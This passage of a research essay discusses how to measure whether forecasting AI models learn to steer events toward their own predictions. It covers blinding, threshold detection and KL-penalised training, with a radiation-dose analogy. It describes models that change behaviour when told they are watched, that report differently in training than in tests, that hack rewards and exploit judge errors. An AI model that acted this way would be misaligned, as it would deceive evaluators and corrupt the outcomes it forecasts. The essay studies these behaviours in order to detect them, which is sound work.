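Bengio and colleagues take the choice among fixed points away from the predictor and give it to a separate program with written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. An experiment can use the same separation to test whether the model's choice makes outcomes lean towards the predictable fixed point. If outcomes still lean that way after a neutral program takes over the choice, the model's choice did not cause the lean.

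Effort is a more indirect measure. Researchers could count how many searches a model makes about depositors' habits, or how much of its reasoning concerns its readers. But an honest forecaster of bank runs also has to study its readers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can forecast the effects of its own published answers without choosing answers to cause those effects. Effort is somewhat more informative under the linear dial, where the baseline is accurate whatever the readers do. Low effort is little evidence against outcome-shaping, because a copy that habitually reports 0.80 may not need to think about depositors at all.

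Stated reasoning can be more revealing. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning, the transcript of a First Republic Bank call with investors and asked it to rate the bank's business sentiment for April 2023 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt added that the rating would later help to predict stock returns, the reasoning mentioned the bank's failure on 1 May, after the month being rated, and the rating was −0.55. Without that sentence, the reasoning kept to the transcript and the rating was 0.3. In this pair of answers, the reasoning shows why the ratings differed. Other models may omit the real reason, and a model can also discuss its influence at length and then report the baseline.

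All five measures fail if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Small changes in wording can be enough to alter a model's style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2, with 20 in each of five conditions. They told the copies that university researchers were monitoring them, that unnamed observers were, that an AI auditor was, that nobody was, or that researchers were the audience but were not monitoring. Between the first and last rounds, vocabulary diversity rose by about 24% to 25% under human monitoring, 22% under the AI auditor and 18% with only an audience. These results show that the model's style changed with the description of the observer, but the study did not test forecasting.

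A copy that reports 0.80 in training and 0.62 in tests would appear not to have learned outcome-shaping in the crossed design. Researchers can guard against this by recording reports from the end of training, when the score still counts, and comparing them with test reports at the same leverage. A gap would suggest that the copy distinguishes training from tests.

### Hiding how an answer will be used

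Experimenters can also blind the answerer, either by keeping its answers from readers, as in the counterfactual oracle's erasures, or by keeping it from knowing what its answers are for. Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to hide the answers' purpose.

In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues had the smaller model GPT-4o-mini rate investor calls from 2022 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They used two prompts that were identical except that one added a sentence saying the rating would help to predict returns. For each prompt, they compared the monthly share returns of the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of companies. Before October 2023, when the model's knowledge ends, the gap was 1.07% without the sentence and 1.55% with it. After that, the gaps were 2.24% and 2.27%, so disclosure no longer helped. The researchers infer that the added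 sentence had led the model to draw on what it had learned about past returns.

The ratings could not affect the returns, which had already happened, so an answer can change when its use is disclosed even if it has no influence on the outcome. In a graded experiment, freshly simulated questions would rule out memory as the cause, but the words "depositors will read this forecast" might still make a model more cautious or more emphatic. Researchers can test the copies trained at α = 0 and α = 0.4 with and without this sentence. If it changes both copies' reports equally, the model is reacting to the wording. Only the extra change in the copy trained with leverage (α = 0.4) counts towards outcome-shaping.

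A model may still infer the disclosed information from context when the sentence is left out. When Cao and colleagues replaced the sentence with a short exchange before the prompt in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict returns, the ratings shifted about as much as under open disclosure. Instructing the model to audit its reasoning for hindsight reduced the effect by roughly 45%.

Asking a model to ignore information can move its answers further from those it would give without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared the answers with those the models gave when the prompt omitted both.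 GPT-4.1's preference for "yes" over "no", measured in log odds, differed between the two conditions by 3.85 on average. When they asked it to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, the difference from its answers to the prompts that omitted them grew to 9.24. For Qwen, the difference grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

Using a fresh copy that had never seen the details did work. When Christian and Mazor gave each model such a copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and another person, the models still followed the blinded copy more often when it sided with the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when it did and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly.

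The same procedure would make a good test of forecasts. Researchers could get a forecast from a fresh copy of the answerer whose prompt never mentions readers, show it to the answerer, and ask what figure to publish. If the forecast is 0.60 and the answerer still publishes 0.80, the reason can't be that it lacked an honest estimate. It might distrust the copy's forecast, so researchers would also need to run the test on questions whose outcomes the answerer can't influence, and compare how often it overrides the forecast in each case.

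The wording of the blinded prompt matters too. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes a model that has been told nobody is watching from a model whose prompt doesn't mention observers at all. Only the first has to decide whether to trust a claim about observation. This distinction is conceptual, and Covas and Hidalgo Toledo can't settle it because all five of their prompts mention observation. A graded experiment should therefore include both a prompt that doesn't mention observers and one that says nobody will read the answer. If the forecasts differ between the two, the statement itself has had an effect.

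### The world in which nobody reads the answer

Better blinding can't meet one objection to unread answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that someone who asks a question and reads the answer is not in the situation described by "assuming I never learn this answer". If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the forecast doesn't apply to their actual situation.

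Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. With no forecast, the chance is 0.4. Under his formula for their reactions, publishing 0.4 discourages people and lowers the chance to about 0.31, so the original figure is no use to a founder who has read it. Publishing 0.31 lowers the chance again, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1, which remains accurate when published. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 would also remain accurate, but corrections that start at 0.4 never reach them.

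This complaint is correct about advice, but whether it applies to experimental baselines depends on how readers respond. On the linear dial, the unread forecast and the accurate published forecast are both b, so an unread answer remains a fair comparison at every level of leverage. But for the simulated company that would earn 6 without a prediction, an honest oracle would predict 6 in private and 10.5 in public, and an experimenter would be wrong to count the difference of 4.5 as outcome-shaping.

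The startup needs two baselines. The distance from the unread answer of 0.4 measures the total effect of publication. The distance from 0.1, where honest corrections lead, measures how far the answerer has departed from following its readers' reactions. A copy that publishes 0.9 is 0.5 away from the first baseline and 0.8 from the second. Heitzig would prevent the choice by having the oracle report a range picked by a fixed rule. Under mild conditions on how readers respond to ranges, that range runs from the fixed point that corrections reach to the no-information chance, here 0.1 to 0.4.

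Even the first baseline needs care, because people can infer something from a refusal to answer. Heitzig uses the no-information chance to represent how people react when the oracle declines to answer. Depositors who learn that a bank's usual forecaster declined to give a figure may well withdraw their money. An unread control therefore works best if the simulated readers don't know that anyone asked for a forecast.

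Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention. Their predictor estimates what would happen if a given figure were published, rather than falsely assuming that nobody reads the answer. Researchers could ask an answerer for such estimates for several figures, then ask which figure it would publish. An answerer might correctly say that publishing 0.60 would leave the event's chance at 0.60 and publishing 0.80 would raise it to 0.68. If it then publishes 0.80, it has not misjudged the event. Researchers can check the estimates by replaying the simulated month with each figure in turn, but the replays don't show whether the answerer uses the estimates when it decides what to publish.

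## When does a curve show a threshold, and when does it only look like one?

Suppose researchers measure outcome-shaping at leverage levels of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and find almost none up to 0.25 and nearly the maximum from 0.5 upwards. To describe the curve, they need its *width*, the range of leverage over which outcome-shaping climbs from 10% to 90% of its full rise. A smooth curve has a width that covers much of the scale. A steep curve has a small width, but copies trained at levels within it still show intermediate amounts of outcome-shaping. A discontinuous curve has zero width, so intermediate amounts never appear, however closely the researchers space the levels.

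No experiment can establish that a rise has a width of exactly zero, because a gap always remains between neighbouring levels. In this example, the rise could fill the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.5 or happen all at once at 0.31. Researchers can only put an upper limit on the width, which they can lower by adding levels.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work. The benchmark gave 12 language models chains of tasks of varying length. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, and was sharply higher at five. Because the steepest rise came at the longest length tested, it could be a threshold or part of an accelerating curve.

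### Jumps in one run and jumps in the average

Researchers have argued over a similar question since 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an ability can improve smoothly while scores on an all-or-nothing test seem to jump. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if every word is right. If the chance of getting each word right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

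The same thing can happen with leverage. Suppose a question has a baseline of 0.6 and is scored with the Brier score, and the researchers count a report as shaped only if it is more than 0.1 from the baseline. A perfect score-maximiser exaggerates at every level of leverage above zero, but its report passes 0.7 only when α exceeds ⅓ (a new calculation). The count would show a threshold at α = ⅓ even though the reports have none there.

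But some jumps also appear in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their error on the training text instead of their size. Once this error fell below a certain level, accuracy on multiple-choice questions started to improve, and so did two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability given to the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, so the jump is hard to attribute to any one measure.

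Both sides mostly compared one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training 200 times at each size, each time with a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs changed more gradually.

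Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of a language model with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored at least 25%. The runs at 10% also formed two clusters on a continuous measure of error, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), so the clusters were not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

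One change in these experiments was abrupt. No model learned to add longer numbers until it had three layers or, when Zhao and colleagues varied the width, two attention heads per layer. Some runs succeeded at that size, though most didn't until the model was well past it. Average accuracy can also change abruptly. In a task about forming English questions, it jumped from near zero to 80% when the share of examples that taught the right rule reached 10%.

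In a graded-leverage experiment, the average could hide large differences between training runs. If half the copies trained at leverage α = 0.4 steer as hard as they can and half don't steer at all, the average describes none of them, and a developer who trains one model will get one of the two extremes. Researchers therefore need several runs at every level and should publish each run's result as well as the average.

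How many runs an experiment needs depends on how much the runs vary, which differs widely between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and found a range of 7.7 percentage points in the average score, more than any change to the data or training method had produced. The share of answers that omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. But in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was below 0.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7% to 1.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

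### A smooth curve that looks like a threshold

A common form of reinforcement learning can produce an apparent threshold even when every run behaves the same way. Many developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

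Sort the model's reports into honest ones and shaped ones. Let s₀ be the share of shaped reports before training and s the share afterwards. Suppose a shaped report scores αΔ more than an honest one on average, so Δ is the gain at full leverage. The penalty is smallest if training leaves the relative frequencies within each group alone, so the training goal depends only on s:

sαΔ − β[s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))]

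Setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + αΔ/β

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the equivalent formula for any reward with two values. This formula is a special case of an older result, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s. In the general result, training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add to one.

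The share s is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the leverage α. Its midpoint, where half of all reports are shaped, is at α = (β/Δ) ln((1 − s₀)/s₀). The share climbs from 10% to 90% over a width of 2 ln 9 × β/Δ, or about 4.39β/Δ. For a behaviour that starts in one report in a thousand (s₀ = 0.001), the midpoint is 0.35 and the width is 0.22 when β/Δ = 0.05. When β/Δ = 0.01, the midpoint is 0.07 and the width is 0.04.

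| Leverage α | Shaped reports, β/Δ = 0.2 | β/Δ = 0.05 | β/Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 100% | 100% |

None of the three curves has a threshold. All are straight lines in log odds, and with β/Δ = 0.05, each extra 0.1 of leverage multiplies the odds of a shaped report by 7.4, starting from the first step. Even so, outcome-shaping seems to begin near the top of the scale with the strongest penalty, the middle column rises steeply around one third, and the last column seems to jump just above zero.

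A numerical test for jumps can easily mislead when there are only a few levels. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a score that divides the whole range of results by the median difference between neighbouring model sizes, and an ability counts as sudden if it scores above 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, although the last step looks like a jump. The last column of the table would score far above 100 even though its curve is continuous, because most of its levels lie on the curve's flat top, where neighbouring results barely differ.

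Changing the starting rate, s₀, moves the curve's midpoint but not its width. With β/Δ = 0.05, the midpoint is 0.35 when s₀ is 0.001, 0.23 when s₀ is 0.01, and 0.11 when s₀ is 0.1. If a larger model is more inclined to shape outcomes before training starts, its curve will shift left and keep its shape.

A fixed cost of shaping, c, moves the midpoint the other way, by c/Δ. The Brier score imposes such a cost. For a report at a distance d above a baseline b, the expected gain over honesty is

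α[d(2b − 1) + 2d²] − d²

The bracket is Δ and the last term is the penalty. With b = 0.6, reporting 0.8 has a Δ of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.04, so it is worthwhile only when α exceeds ⅓. With s₀ = 0.001 and β/Δ = 0.05, the midpoint moves from 0.35 to 0.68. If β were close to zero, almost the whole rise would happen at α = ⅓, where reporting 0.8 becomes worthwhile. That would be a real threshold, but only for a model choosing between 0.6 and 0.8. Smaller distortions become worthwhile at lower values of α, such as 0.045 for reporting 0.61.

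A strong penalty can also hide the behaviour. With β = 0.04 and the same choice of reports, full leverage raises the rate of shaping from 0.1% to only 0.7%, a nearly flat curve that mainly reflects the penalty.

These figures are new calculations, and they assume that training reaches the best possible balance between score and penalty. Dymetman gives two reasons why it may not. The model may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of outputs, and the training algorithm may get stuck before finding the best mixture the model can represent. In his example, a small model writes sequences of three symbols and earns a reward when the first symbol matches the last. As the penalty weakens, its success rate approaches 100%, as the formula predicts, but it writes just one of the nine rewarded sequences almost every time. A copy trained at high leverage might likewise settle on one way of shaping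 outcomes, and a test for a different way would not detect it.

Some developers drop the penalty entirely, as Dymetman notes, and the amount of training can then take its place. In the simplest model of learning, each update multiplies an output's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size. After T updates, the result is the same as with a penalty of β = 1/(ηT), so doubling the training halves both the midpoint and the width of the curve. An apparent threshold at 0.35 would move to 0.17.

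*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of all rollouts hack. In real training, models that hacked more beforehand sometimes took much longer to reach onset than models that hacked less, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. These results don't refute the logistic formula, which describes where training should end up, but they make it a poor guide to when a run of fixed length will begin to show outcome-shaping.

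### Behaviour that training rarely samples

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces during training. If a copy produces a certain kind of shaped answer once in a million rollouts, and a training run has 100,000 rollouts, the chance that the answer appears at all is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. In the other 90% or so of runs, the copy gets no reward for it at any level of leverage, whatever the ideal curve looks like.

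Now suppose the researchers train one copy at each of six levels, and that a copy always adopts this answer once it has tried it. In about 35% of such experiments, exactly one level would show outcome-shaping. If that were the highest level, the researchers would probably report a threshold, even though it differed from the others only by luck. A run would need about 3 million rollouts for a 95% chance of producing the answer at least once, and one success may not be enough for the copy to learn it.

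Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the starting rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear. The largest probabilities rise predictably as they examine more queries, which lets them forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. When an answerer reports only a percentage, researchers can read the probability of each possible report from the model. They could then calculate how many runs should encounter a given distortion, and add a few examples of it to every run if the number is too low.

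### Two starting points, two endings

Training runs can end in different places even when the behaviour is sampled often. At high leverage under the Brier score, a copy's starting report can decide whether it ends at 0 or at 1. With a baseline of 0.6 and α = 0.7, the tipping point is 0.425. An ordinary forecasting test would not distinguish a copy that starts at 0.42 from one that starts at 0.43, but after training the event has an 18% chance with the first and an 88% chance with the second.

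The tipping point rises with leverage. Suppose the copies start with reports scattered around 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Leverage α | Tipping point | Copies that end at 0 | Average final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.425 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.488 | 77% | 0.23 |

Every copy ends at an extreme, but the average report falls gradually. Around α = 0.72 the average passes through 0.6, the honest report, so a researcher who looked only at averages could conclude that the copies had stopped shaping outcomes. A researcher with one run per level might see reports of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and place a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. With different seeds, the threshold could easily appear somewhere else.

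### Effects too small to detect

A smooth curve can appear to have a threshold if the measurement is too weak to detect small effects. Suppose the researchers run each finished copy's forecasts through the simulator and count how often the event happens. With a baseline of 0.6 and the Brier score, the ideal report at α = 0.2 raises the chance of the event by only 0.0067. The researchers would need about 42,000 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level.

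| Leverage α | Ideal shift in outcome probability | Outcomes needed | Chance of detection with 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,200,000 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 42,000 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 3,700 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 290 | over 99% |

With 1,000 outcomes per level, an experiment would most likely find nothing significant up to α = 0.3 and a clear effect at 0.4, even though the copies would have been shaping outcomes at the lower levels too. At α = 0.1, the chance of detection is no better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

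The reports are much easier to measure. At α = 0.2 the ideal report is 0.633. If single reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 18 of them are enough to distinguish an average of 0.633 from 0.6. But reports from the same trained copy are not independent. If the averages of different copies also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the researchers need about 18 separately trained copies, even with thousands of reports from each. The baseline forecasts may also be biased, and if the researchers account for this by comparing the results with copies trained at α = 0, they need about 35 copies at each level.

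### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The *linear no-threshold model* holds that every dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Hardly anyone disputes the harm at high doses, but the effect of low doses is hard to detect because about 40% of Americans develop cancer in their lifetime. Researchers have to find "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background", as David Brenner of Columbia University puts it in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

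A 40% background risk produces as much statistical noise as a forecasting question with a baseline of 0.6. If a dose raised the lifetime risk by one percentage point, a study would need about 38,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At a tenth of that dose, the linear model predicts a tenth of the effect, and the study would need 3.8 million people in each group.

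Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* describes an analysis in which solid cancers rose significantly among women who received 125 to 175 milligray. The rise among women who received 20 to 125 milligray was not significant, nor was the rise among men below 300 milligray. Treating the lowest dose with a significant rise as a threshold would imply that men tolerate more than twice as much radiation as women. An earlier analysis of the survivors had found a significant increase below 100 millisieverts, roughly 100 milligray for this kind of radiation.

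Supporters of a threshold often argue from the same lack of significant results. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the literature and found that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 100 millisieverts at low dose rates. They recommended raising the annual limit for the public from 1 millisievert to 5. But the lack of significant findings is weak evidence for a threshold, because so few of the studies could have detected the effect. The researchers' other argument, that cells repair damage from low doses, is better because it gives a reason for the curve to bend.

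An executive order asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider setting a dose below which radiation would count as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission concluded that the evidence did not support such a threshold. It kept the linear model but proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The commission had to act before the shape of the curve was settled, and it treated that question and the strictness of the rule as separate decisions.

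Fitting different curves to the survivor data has not settled the question either. In *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, a critic of the linear model points out that a curve with an added quadratic term fits better than a straight line, though not significantly. Dropkin (2007), in *Low dose radiation and cancer in A-bomb survivors*, looked only at survivors exposed to less than 20 millisieverts. He found that curved models fitted several cancers much better than straight lines, and that even a straight line fitted to these survivors put the risk far above what the full data would predict. His models also estimated a separate delay between exposure and death for each type of cancer, which gave them more room to fit chance patterns. Still, a line extrapolated from high doses can understate the effect of low doses as well as overstate it.

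*Cancer risk at low doses of ionizing radiation* says that regulators adopted the linear model pragmatically, despite its unproven assumptions, because the survivor data are too imprecise below about 200 millisieverts. Researchers who study leverage are in a better position because they set the amount of leverage, know the baseline and can train more copies. When they find no effect at a low level, they should state the largest effect that their data cannot rule out. "No significant shift at α = 0.2" could mean that the data rule out any shift above 0.001, or only shifts above 0.03, and only the smaller limit would count against a gradual curve.

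### Choosing the levels and comparing the fits

A first pass with the six levels from the start of this section shows roughly where the rise is. If β/Δ is 0.05 and shaping has no fixed cost, the share of shaped reports climbs from 10% to 90% between α = 0.24 and 0.46. Only one of the six levels, 0.25, lies in that range, so a second pass might use levels 0.05 apart from 0.2 to 0.5. If β/Δ is 0.01, the same rise happens between 0.05 and 0.09, and the levels would have to be about 0.01 apart.

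If the true share is one half, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.16 with ten copies per level and 0.10 with 25. Training ten copies at each level in both passes takes 130 runs. The second pass should use new copies even at levels the first pass covered. The researchers chose the interval because its ends looked different, and part of that difference was probably chance. Reusing the old results would make the rise look steeper than it is.

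The researchers can then fit a straight line, a logistic curve and a broken line that stays flat up to a breakpoint and rises after it. They should judge each fit by how well it predicts copies left out of the fitting, because a broken line has more parameters than a straight one and will always fit the included copies at least as well. They should also include the ideal curve for the chosen questions as a candidate. Under the Brier score, this curve bends where the best report reaches 0 or 1, and for evenly balanced questions it has a real jump, so those questions need a separate fit.

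The logistic curve and the broken line differ most where the rise begins. With β/Δ = 0.05 and s₀ = 0.001, the logistic curve predicts about 20 shaped reports in every 1,000 at α = 0.15, while a broken line with its breakpoint at α = 0.2 predicts one. Near the midpoint, the two can be almost impossible to distinguish, so most of the extra copies should go just below the apparent onset. Plotting the results in log odds also helps, because the logistic curve becomes straight and a real breakpoint still shows as a bend.

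### Lowering the leverage again

Another test is to raise one copy's leverage step by step, then lower it again, and see whether its behaviour follows the same curve on the way down. This checks whether habits carry over between levels, which the main experiment is designed to prevent by training a separate copy at each level.

The logistic formula gives one best rate for each level of leverage, so a copy that trains for long enough should retrace the curve, provided that the penalty still refers to the original starting model. The two pulls under the Brier score instead predict that a copy's final report can depend on its earlier training. With a baseline of 0.6, a copy that starts with a report of 0.4 goes to 0 when trained at α = 0.7. If the researchers then lower α to 0.6, the tipping point falls to 0.3, but the copy is already at 0 and stays there. A new copy that starts at 0.4 and trains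 only at α = 0.6 goes to 1. The two copies give opposite answers even though they now have the same leverage. The older copy leaves 0 only when α drops below about 0.55, and then it climbs to 1.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a test of this kind that varied β instead of leverage. β is a setting in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some copies trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Others trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the copies that started at 0.02 did worse on logic, averaging −0.12 against +0.29 (p = 0.032). A second statistical test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The copies that started at 0.02 also trained for twice as many steps, which could account for part of the gap. A graded-leverage experiment would need control copies that spend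 the same total number of steps at a single level.

Persistence can also come from a lack of alternatives. A copy that always reports 0 gives the algorithm no other report to compare with 0, so it may keep reporting 0 at any leverage. Occasionally replacing the copy's report with a random one during training would show whether it can still learn from alternatives. If the system keeps notes between questions, the researchers should clear those too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models with a memory that carried over between games tended to keep hacking once they had begun.

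A copy whose reports return to the baseline may still have changed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models that were matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability still diverged when given the same further training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that how earlier rewards had been assigned changed how fast a model learned later, a difference that its current answers may not reveal. After lowering the leverage, researchers should therefore raise it again and count the steps until outcome-shaping returns. If it returns much faster than it appears in a new copy, the first exposure had a lasting effect that the reports didn't show.

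### Predictions fixed in advance

An experimenter who has already seen the results can find a threshold in almost any set of points by choosing the measure, cut-off or levels to suit. The logistic model protects against this unusually well because it can leave nothing to adjust. The researchers know β, can measure s₀ in the starting model, and can calculate Δ and the fixed cost from the simulator, so they can write down the midpoint and width before they train any copies. If the rise comes where they predicted, they don't need to assume that the copies changed abruptly.

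*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and used other language models as judges, whose mistakes the trained models could exploit. Before training, it committed to a prediction of which type of mistake each model would exploit first, with a 90% range, and to a definition of an onset. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted had to be at least 0.05 above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. Measuring from the starting value excluded the judge's ordinary errors, and requiring two evaluations guarded against one lucky batch.

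Such a rule locates an onset but doesn't show that the change was sudden, since a smoothly rising curve also crosses 0.05 at some point. *SimHack* also assigns the last training step as the onset for runs that never cross the line, which suits its forecasts but makes these runs look like ones with a late onset. The equivalent in a leverage experiment would be to record an onset of α = 1 for copies that showed no outcome-shaping at any level.

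Even when everything is fixed in advance, an experiment can still be too small to show a threshold. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had 24 core runs (four judges, two sets of problems and three seeds), and its test for a dose-response relationship gave p = 0.056. That narrowly misses the usual 0.05 standard for saying the dose had any effect, and describing the shape of a curve takes far more data than showing that it rises.

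## What have the closest experiments found?

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, which would train a language model to answer questions at several set levels of influence over how those questions resolve. Three searches of a preprint archive and one of the wider web on 4 December 2026 found no such study, but four searches could easily have missed one.

The gap is less surprising because neighbouring fields focus on other problems. Developers of forecasting models, such as Ye and colleagues, train on events that have already happened, so their models have no leverage over the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists what forecasting agents can do before they answer: retrieve information, call tools, write to memory, delegate and stop. These actions are meant to help an agent reach a forecast, not to change the event. Theorists of performative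 prediction do study forecasts that change events, but Kehrenberg and colleagues describe them as looking for algorithms whose models perform well on the data those models bring about. By that standard, a model that successfully steers events towards its predictions is doing well. Researchers who study reward hacking would call the same behaviour a fault, but they have varied factors other than leverage.

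### A false forecast that pays off later

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is the oldest of the close precedents and still one of the nearest. It uses a prediction problem in which a false forecast makes the next round easier. A learner predicts two numbers every round and is penalized by its squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. The second number is always noisy. The first has variance σ² unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first is exactly zero.

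A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 per round to the learner's error on the second number and, from the next round on, reduces its error on the first by σ². Steering therefore lowers the learner's overall error whenever σ² is above 0.25 (a new calculation). But ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce that prediction's own error, and the benefit of steering comes a round later. Learners trained this way almost never steered.

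Many learners made false predictions once Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that selects among learners. The loop used population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The copies include the learners' weights as well as their settings, so the method can spread a habit of false prediction directly. The penalty for errors was the same as before, and false predictions had always reduced later errors, but the outer loop now compared learners on those later errors.

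This comparison varies the training method but keeps influence at its maximum, since a false prediction always removes the noise. Researchers could turn it into a graded test by letting the false prediction remove the noise only with probability α. Steering would then improve the long-run score when α exceeds 0.25/σ², which is 0.25 if σ² is 1. The best prediction would jump at that point from 0 to just above 0.5, because the noise depends only on whether the prediction passes 0.5. To look for a threshold in the learner itself, researchers would first have to make the noise change gradually with the prediction.

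### Playing against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues also reduced the same conflict to two actions. A learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting earns −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight in training, so a learner that works as intended defects. Cooperation is the equivalent of outcome-shaping here.

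Without an outer loop, the learners defected. Many cooperated under population-based training, but only when populations were large and the intervals between selections were short. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, which are too few sizes, too far apart, to show whether cooperation sets in gradually or suddenly as the population grows.

The outer loop also produced cooperation when it selected learners after every step, although it then compared only one round's reward. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the outer loop favors the cooperator. A cooperator that switches to defection scores 0.5 once and is copied, but in the next round it plays against its own defection and scores −0.5. To test whether counting rewards over a longer period could also produce cooperation, Krueger and colleagues tried a different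 outer loop that adds up the rewards over the whole interval. It did so only when the interval was longer than one step.

Cooperation can arise without any outer loop. Q-learning, in the form Krueger and colleagues used, keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. A learner that mostly repeats itself will mostly cooperate after cooperating, so its average for cooperation includes high rewards that earlier cooperation caused. Of 30 runs with the same settings, 10 ended up cooperating most of the time and the others learned to defect, so an average over all 30 would describe neither group. Cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. They had to start each learner after a round of cooperation and give it one artificial memory of mutual defection, because without that kind of start every learner defected.

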